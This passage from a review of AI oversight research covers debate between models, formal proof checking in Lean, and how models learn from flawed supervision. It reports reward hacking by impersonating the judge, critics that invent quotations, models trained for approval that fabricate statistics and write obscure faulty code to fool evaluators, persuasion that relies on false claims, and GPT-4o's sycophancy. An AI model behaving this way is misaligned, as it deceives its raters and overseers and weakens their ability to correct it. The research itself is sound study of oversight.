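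The increase with debate was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests. The percentages imply that the debate group had only about 92 people, and their final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also started below 50%, so some of the increase could have come from people changing their minds at random. The final difference of about nine percentage points between debate and consultancy could easily occur by chance in groups of this size.

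Results from another group give some support to this finding. These participants' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debates, although the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussing the debates with each other afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Combining people's separate verdicts worked better than discussion, especially when more confident people's verdicts counted for more, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

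Weaker AI models mostly did not benefit from the same debates. The table shows their results when the researchers did not instruct them to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
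| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

In the table, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and most of these models probably already knew the facts. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, the results were still mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly improved, while GPT-5.2 barely did.

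Panels of AI judges also did poorly. Increasing their size from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. When copies of the same model discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). In panels of different models, wrong answers were more likely to change than correct ones.

The table also shows that people did much worse than the deferral baseline. After a debate between two copies of a strong model, they were right 57.6% of the time, while several weaker models scored at least 85% without any debate. A person who trusted one of those models would have done much better by accepting its answer. Debate could still be useful, because it is meant for cases in which people can't trust a model, but the experiment does not show that people can match the models they are supposed to supervise.

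Specialists could do better, because they can recognise a false claim about their own field. But they might also have stronger prior beliefs, and participants who were more confident at the start seemed to learn somewhat less from the debates, though the difference was not significant. The task was also simple, since participants chose between short factual statements. The researchers wrote these statements themselves and did not ask experts to verify them.

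### Debate as a source of labels

Debate could also help AI raters produce the labels used in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this, without training a model, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose solutions a computer could check. A strong model wrote and defended a solution, a copy of that model criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right.

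The critic could agree with the solution, unlike a debater assigned a side. In the consultancy comparison, the strong model defended its own solution with no critic. This is a harder test for debate than the older comparisons, which made the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time.

The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones.

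| Model that solved and criticised | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

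In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is valuable for training because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

To help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic was involved, and treated its disagreement as evidence to summarise. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 to 7.3 points, which is another reason for caution.

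Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first response, so these judges were getting something closer to the help of an ordinary AI critic, which is cheaper to run, than to a long exchange that gradually narrows to one point.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the study, recommends testing the critic and the judge before using debate for a new kind of task. This is sensible, since five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. But the test needs reference answers, so for legal or medical work, experts would first have to judge a sample of the answers themselves.

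### Training a model against a critic

Google DeepMind went further and trained a model through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the reward. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge did not change during training and never saw the reference answers.

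The same model learned to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge read each solution and critique eight times, and the author's reward was the share of verdicts that favoured the solution. If six of the eight did, the author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the comparison run, the judge read the solution without a critique. A third run used an answer key instead of the judge.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
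|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, a gain of only about two percentage points. The more important difference appeared later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without reference answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps it there is much safer than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

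In the run without a critic, the author learned to hack the reward by adding comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the author did not learn to impersonate the judge, but it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

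Debate also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to 50 words. In that case, accuracy held up better if the author could reply to the critique. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding that extra rounds made no difference, perhaps because the judge was so weak or because these models had trained for the exchange.

But the critic also learned bad habits. Some prompts told it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it for persuading the judge that they were wrong, so late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. With the weakened judge, it often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the author had misread the question.

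Without a length limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by swaying the judge with very long critiques. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words. They think training through debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers add restrictions like this. A short critique may be enough to identify an arithmetic mistake but too short to explain a subtle problem in a merger agreement.

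Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026) with a less favourable result. Training made that model better at mathematics, but its critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the study's easier problems, and they think this is why the researchers restricted its reasoning. DeepMind also used more capable models than Wells and colleagues did, and adjusted all of the trained model's parameters. Any of these differences might explain the results, but comparing the two studies can't show which.

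It is also unclear why the critic helped. It may have exposed flaws the judge would have missed, as the theory predicts, or it may only have made the judge harder to exploit. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, which reports experiments on simple image-recognition tasks, supports the second explanation. With a fixed judge, debate kept working as the competing models became more capable, while consultancy did not. But debate was barely better than combining the same judge's verdicts on randomly chosen parts of the image, with no opponent. When the judge was also trained, debate and consultancy worked about equally well.

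The researchers could see whether DeepMind's restrictions were working because the tasks were mathematical, so they could compare the judge's verdicts with known answers throughout training. A developer training a model to write legal advice would have no such answers, and would need experts to check whether the critic was still exposing mistakes or had learned to invent them.

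## When can a mechanical check replace an expert's reading?

DeepMind could tell whether debate was working because it had an answer key. An unsolved problem has no answer key, but a computer can still check a solution written as a formal proof, without any person having to follow the argument. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

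### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. An author writes a theorem and its proof as code. Lean's kernel, a small component, then checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems under fixed rules. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

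Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that every proof must pass the kernel's check, so people need to trust only the kernel, not the proof's author. The check is just as reliable when a model writes the proof by trial and error or in a style nobody can follow.

People writing formal proofs can cite results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. Even so, formal proofs used to take a lot of work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in which AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

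### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The release was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no accompanying paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

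The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Alpöge did not have to write one, because Mathlib already had a statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
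2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one? The volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? Lean's kernel and several other checkers, some by outside developers in other programming languages, all accepted it. They worked on an exported copy that any malicious code in the original files could not affect.

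The first question is the only one that needs a mathematician's judgment. The formal statement is that every point where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. Mathlib defines the function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a refereed paper, described the formal statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adapted it to make the proof easier.

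People also had to check that the proof added no assumptions. Lean lets authors declare axioms, which it accepts without proof, so if an author declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, searched all 175,187 files for anything of this kind and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind these results and found no errors.

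Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had found the proof. The agent only ran programs. If it had judged the argument, its connection to that company would be a serious weakness. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Shortening the proof could easily have removed an essential step. Because the theorem statements were unchanged, Rubinstein could run the same kinds of checks again, and the shorter version passed them all the next day.

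A proof in ordinary prose was received differently. Torres reports that on the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

The mechanical check established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. By November 22, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide that reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler claims. The guide doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for them.

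### Bugs in the checker

Checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). It also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed.

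Lawrence Paulson took this as evidence against relying on a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, he wrote that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda had caught all of them.

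Lean's developers have since proved that some checkers are sound. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. It comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The remaining risk is a fault in the software that compiles and runs con-leche, so the developers also translated it into a second programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof, as did checkers that Claude did not help write.

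### A correct proof of the wrong statement

No checker can tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard offers this version in Lean:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

It appears to say that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

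This mistake would probably be noticed quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the author had typed `n < 0` instead of `n ≥ 3`, no natural number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a very short proof even though the statement would not apply to any number. When a model writes both the statement and the proof, and its reward depends only on whether Lean accepts them, training will favour statements that are easy to prove.

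An expert can spot the error in one line, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. The proof's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would usually have made the theorem false.

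Models now write such definitions much faster than people can check them, and a mistake in a definition carries over to every later theorem that uses it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI, but they warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a badly done effort to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, which give a rough idea of how often formal code and written mathematics differ. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

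The 13% is not quite an error rate for translation, because OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem, and some of the code seems to have been unfinished. The figure also excludes theorems that are present but subtly wrong, which take longer to find. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal problem statements matched the originals.

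Even when the formal statement matches the theorem, a successful check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a wrong proof and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A developer who used this result to grade the original proof would have marked it correct.

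Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. They argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but not every step of the written proof, which still needs peer review. They do not say that the paper is wrong.

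They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. So no program can guarantee a faithful translation every time, but the result concerns the hardest possible texts and doesn't rule out reliable translation of ordinary ones.

### What it takes to referee a written proof

First Proof, a project organised by four mathematicians, tests AI models on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, and has experts read the models' proofs. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the first set of problems in February, specified no formal grading scheme. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers then found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet.

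*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for the second set, in which 30 expert referees met at Harvard for two days in June to grade 39 solutions from four AI systems. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more.

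Thirty experts working for two days spent a total of 60 working days, or about a day and a half per solution, and no solution was longer than 12 pages. At that rate, refereeing 250,000 pages would take one person at least 32,000 working days, or about 140 years.

Referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. An error called for only minor revisions if the referee was so sure another mathematician could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction. Referees could reasonably differ on this. The best system scored six or seven out of ten, depending on how one counts the borderline answers.

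The referees also disagreed about less serious issues. One recommended minor revisions to a computability theory solution because its wording was unclear, while the other considered it essentially flawless. The editors decided on minor revisions. Some doubts turned out to be unfounded. A referee questioned a step in a geometry proof, but the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

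Other errors were fatal. One solution in probability relied on a lemma presented as a consequence of published work. The referees constructed a counterexample, and all three rejected the solution. The models tended to write out routine steps in detail and pass over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Lean would catch all of this, because it doesn't accept a missing step or a citation to a theorem that nobody has proved in Lean.

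But the referees also caught things Lean would miss. Three solutions to a problem about Möbius bands closely followed a paper by the mathematician who set it, and two did not cite that paper. One copied parts of the argument almost line by line, including the labels. The mathematics was correct, but a journal would probably have rejected such a solution as plagiarism if a person had submitted it.

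This part of the referees' work has become relatively more important as models make fewer mathematical errors. In October, another 30 reviewers spent two days on a third set of ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations.

### Proofs about software

Programmers can also write down a property the code should have, called a specification, and prove that the code has it. This used to be too slow for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

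In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before the proofs would work. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

Suppose a proof shows that a software library (code that other programs reuse) cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the library gives correct results.

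Ruling out memory errors is useful because they are a common cause of security holes. They are also easy to specify, because nobody wants them in any program. Specifying what a program should do is harder. For example, a programmer might require a sorting program to return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the programmer must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. For tax software, an expert would have to write down the relevant tax law with the same precision, including how to treat cases the law leaves unclear.

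Some proofs apply to a simplified version of the software. According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services verified Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, by writing a model of it in Lean and proving security properties of that model. Engineers then ran the model and the real code on the same inputs to see whether they behaved alike. The proof covers every case in the model, but only tests check whether the code that customers use behaves the same way.

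### Why tests are weaker than proofs

A test checks a program on particular inputs, while a proof can cover every input the specification allows. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 580,000 years. Programmers therefore test a small sample and assume the program works on the rest.

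It is riskier to assume that a program which passes its tests is correct when a model trains against those tests, because the model can earn the full reward by handling only the tested cases. Requiring a proof that covers every case prevents this, although the model can still exploit a weak specification. Tests can also reject correct programs, as OpenAI found in its audits of coding benchmarks.

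One advantage of tests is that they run the actual program on an actual machine. A proof may assume that the compiler and hardware work properly, and a test can reveal that they don't.

Most expert work has neither a proof nor a thorough set of tests:

| Work | What a machine can check | What experts still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a formal proof | Every step | Whether the statement and definitions are right |
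| Program with a proved property | That property, on every input it covers | Whether the property is the one that matters |
| Program with tests | The chosen inputs | Whether the tests are fair and cover enough |
| Company valuation | The arithmetic | Whether the assumptions are reasonable |
| Diagnosis or legal advice | Isolated details, such as whether a cited case exists | Almost everything else |

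In the lower rows, experts can still set limits for a machine to enforce. A hospital could prove that its software never recommends more than a maximum dose of a drug. But a pharmacologist would have to choose the maximum, and a dose below it could still be too high for a patient with failing kidneys.

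## What does a model learn from supervision that is sometimes wrong?

When no program can check a model's work, the model trains on labels from people or from graders that imitate them, and some of those labels will be wrong. Isolated errors do little lasting damage, but if raters keep making the same mistake, the model can learn to make it too.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

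Suppose doctors label 1,000 pieces of advice as safe or unsafe. The advice concerns ten drugs, with 100 labels for each, and the right label depends only on the drug. The doctors get 200 of the labels wrong.

If these are random slips, about 20 of the 100 labels for each drug will be wrong. A model that learns the most common label for each drug will get all ten right, so it will be more accurate than the doctors who trained it. But suppose the doctors all learned from an outdated textbook that is wrong about two of the drugs, and make no other mistakes. All 200 labels for those two drugs will be wrong, so the model will repeat the textbook's errors.

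Collecting more labels helps with random slips, but not with mistakes that all the raters share. A shared mistake can even make the labels look more reliable. Two doctors who make random slips will agree 68% of the time, while two who rely on the same textbook will agree 100% of the time. A bad habit that only one doctor has will mostly average out if many others label the same kind of advice, which is a good reason to hire raters who trained in different places.

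In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI compared the effects of random label errors with those of a weaker classifier's mistakes. They trained simple "student" classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions, using the weaker classifier's labels. In one test, the student could easily reproduce the weaker classifier's mistakes, and it ended up little more accurate than its labels. The researchers then took correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the weaker classifier's accuracy. A student trained on these became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random errors to the weaker classifier's labels. The resulting student was about as accurate as the weaker classifier itself, so training had filtered out the added errors but not the original mistakes.

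A rater's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful their labels are for training. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this for a simple class of learners. A supervisor's value depends on which of its errors remain after the student has learned from its labels, and data without correct labels can't fully reveal this. A developer can learn the rest from some carefully checked labels. The number needed depends on what is still uncertain about the supervisors, not on the size of the student's internal representation.

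Reinforcement learning can make raters' shared mistakes much more common, because it changes the answers they judge. Suppose raters should reject any answer that contains an invented statistic, but they approve 95% of such answers, compared with 90% of ordinary ones. If 1 in 100 answers contains an invented statistic at first, this mistake will make fewer than 1% of the labels wrong. But training favours whatever earns more approval. If it continues until every answer contains an invented statistic, 95% of the labels will be wrong, even though the raters judge answers the same way as before.

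### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote solutions to programming problems, which the researchers could check with an average of 34 tests per problem.

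Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged whether the models' answers to the reading questions were correct. They had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python well judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether they were judging a model before or after its training.

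Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows how the evaluators' judgments got worse.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved | All verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on this task | 41.0%, rising to 65.1% | 42.9%, rising to 58.5% |
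| Reading, with a reward model trained on chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7%, rising to 70.2% | 40.8%, rising to 48.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6%, rising to 47.9% | 31.3%, rising to 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

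The trained models were better at making wrong work look right. On a reading question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The original model also invented evidence, but its evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical.

In programming, the trained model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators saw more easily that it was wrong because it was easier to read and failed their first test.

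As a check, the researchers trained models with a reward for correct work. These models became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests the faulty reward caused the problem.

But the experiment may not represent ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs for one of the three setups, repeated the experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They have not shown what would happen in the other two.

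The programming reward was also artificial, since it came from two simple tests rather than people. Wen and colleagues chose it because their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests too. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. It therefore reasonably imitates a hurried student, but a professional reviewer would probably test a program more thoroughly.

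The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model trained on a faulty reward can fool people trying to judge it carefully, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human feedback will produce such a model.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar effect. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also increased misleading language, such as unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

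*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained with a reward that depended only on how far they changed a recipient's beliefs. In a test based on cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, one model invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 rounds of training against a stubborn recipient. After the same amount of training, models used false information in almost every game with a stubborn recipient and in 73% of games with a neutral one. A rater who is hard to convince but doesn't check facts could therefore encourage a model to invent more claims.

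### An update that users liked

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with the other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

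Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some of its expert testers, experienced model designers who talk to each new version before release, were concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it.

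OpenAI had to weigh positive figures against a few experts' vague unease. It finished rolling out the update on April 25 and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision. On April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

The two positive signals were not independent, because training had rewarded the model for pleasing users and the trial then measured whether it pleased them. A larger trial would have measured the same misleading quantity more precisely. The expert testers were few and imprecise, but they were looking for something else, so they could notice what the users' ratings did not show.

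This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up ratings. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. The last change matters most for expert supervision, because experts often notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is.

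### Persuasion and trained raters

Models can now change people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to.

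The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to research them and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Debaters who then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, and professional fundraisers increased them by 7 pence.

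Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

These claims did not have to be true to be persuasive. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones, since their sense of having been lied to was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had heard.

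This evidence doesn't show that a model can persuade a cardiologist to approve a dangerous prescription. The participants were members of the public discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree, and nobody had asked them to check what they read. A trained rater, by contrast, usually knows the subject, may have time to look things up, and judges answers that are often simply right or wrong.

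Evidence on whether knowledge protects people from AI persuasion is also limited. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Because these figures compare AI with human persuaders, they don't show how much knowledge reduces AI's own effect.

The findings about volume are more relevant to raters. If checking a claim takes two minutes, a rater with half an hour can check all of 12 claims but only 15 of 37, and will have to take the other 22 on trust. Limiting the length of answers should help, as it did when Google DeepMind trained a model through debate.

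Five to ten months later, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who took part in a follow-up. But a rater records a verdict within minutes, so the label will already be in the training data by the time they change their mind.

Hackenburg and colleagues prompted existing models to be persuasive but did not train them on the results. Training for approval could make a model better at persuading its own raters, because the model would have thousands of chances to learn their habits.

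### A student that outperforms its supervisor

Some errors in supervision do little harm because a strong model can already do much of what its supervisor is trying to teach. A model that can write complicated software, for example, probably has some ability to judge whether a program does what the user asked, so the labels only need to train it to use that ability. The model may then outperform the weaker supervisor that labelled its training data, which is called weak-to-strong generalization.

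Burns and colleagues introduced a way to study this without waiting for models that surpass human experts. A small model plays the part of the human supervisor and labels a set of examples. A much larger model, the student, trains on those labels. The researchers also train a copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. This is called the strong ceiling. The measure of success is:

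**performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)**

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if every label had been correct. In one of their experiments, an old image-recognition system that was right 56.6% of the time supervised a newer one. The newer system reached 64.2% with these labels and 74.9% with correct ones:

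**(64.2 − 56.6) ÷ (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 ÷ 18.3 ≈ 0.42**

The student therefore gained 42% of what perfect labels would have added. The score doesn't measure the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the supervisor were at 74% and the ceiling at 75%, a difference of half a percentage point in the student's result would change the score by 0.5.

Their main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied by task.

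| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The last task is the closest to expert supervision, because developers use it to build reward models. If a supervisor picks the better answer 65% of the time, and the student could reach 75% with correct labels, recovering a tenth of the gap would bring the student to only 66%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for models well beyond human ability.

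Simple changes to training helped. One rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical score on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method doesn't work in every setting, and it relies on the student being right when the two disagree. That is reasonable for a question about grammar, but not when the supervisor is a patient describing what they want.

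The researchers improved the preference predictions by first training the student on the conversations without labels, which raised its score by 0.1 to 0.2.

Too much training on weak labels can undo the benefit. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, even before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best point would have added about 0.15 to the score on the language tasks, but finding that point required correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for avoiding excessive training on weak labels, and also finds that the supervisor must already be reasonably good.

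### AI agents work on the problem

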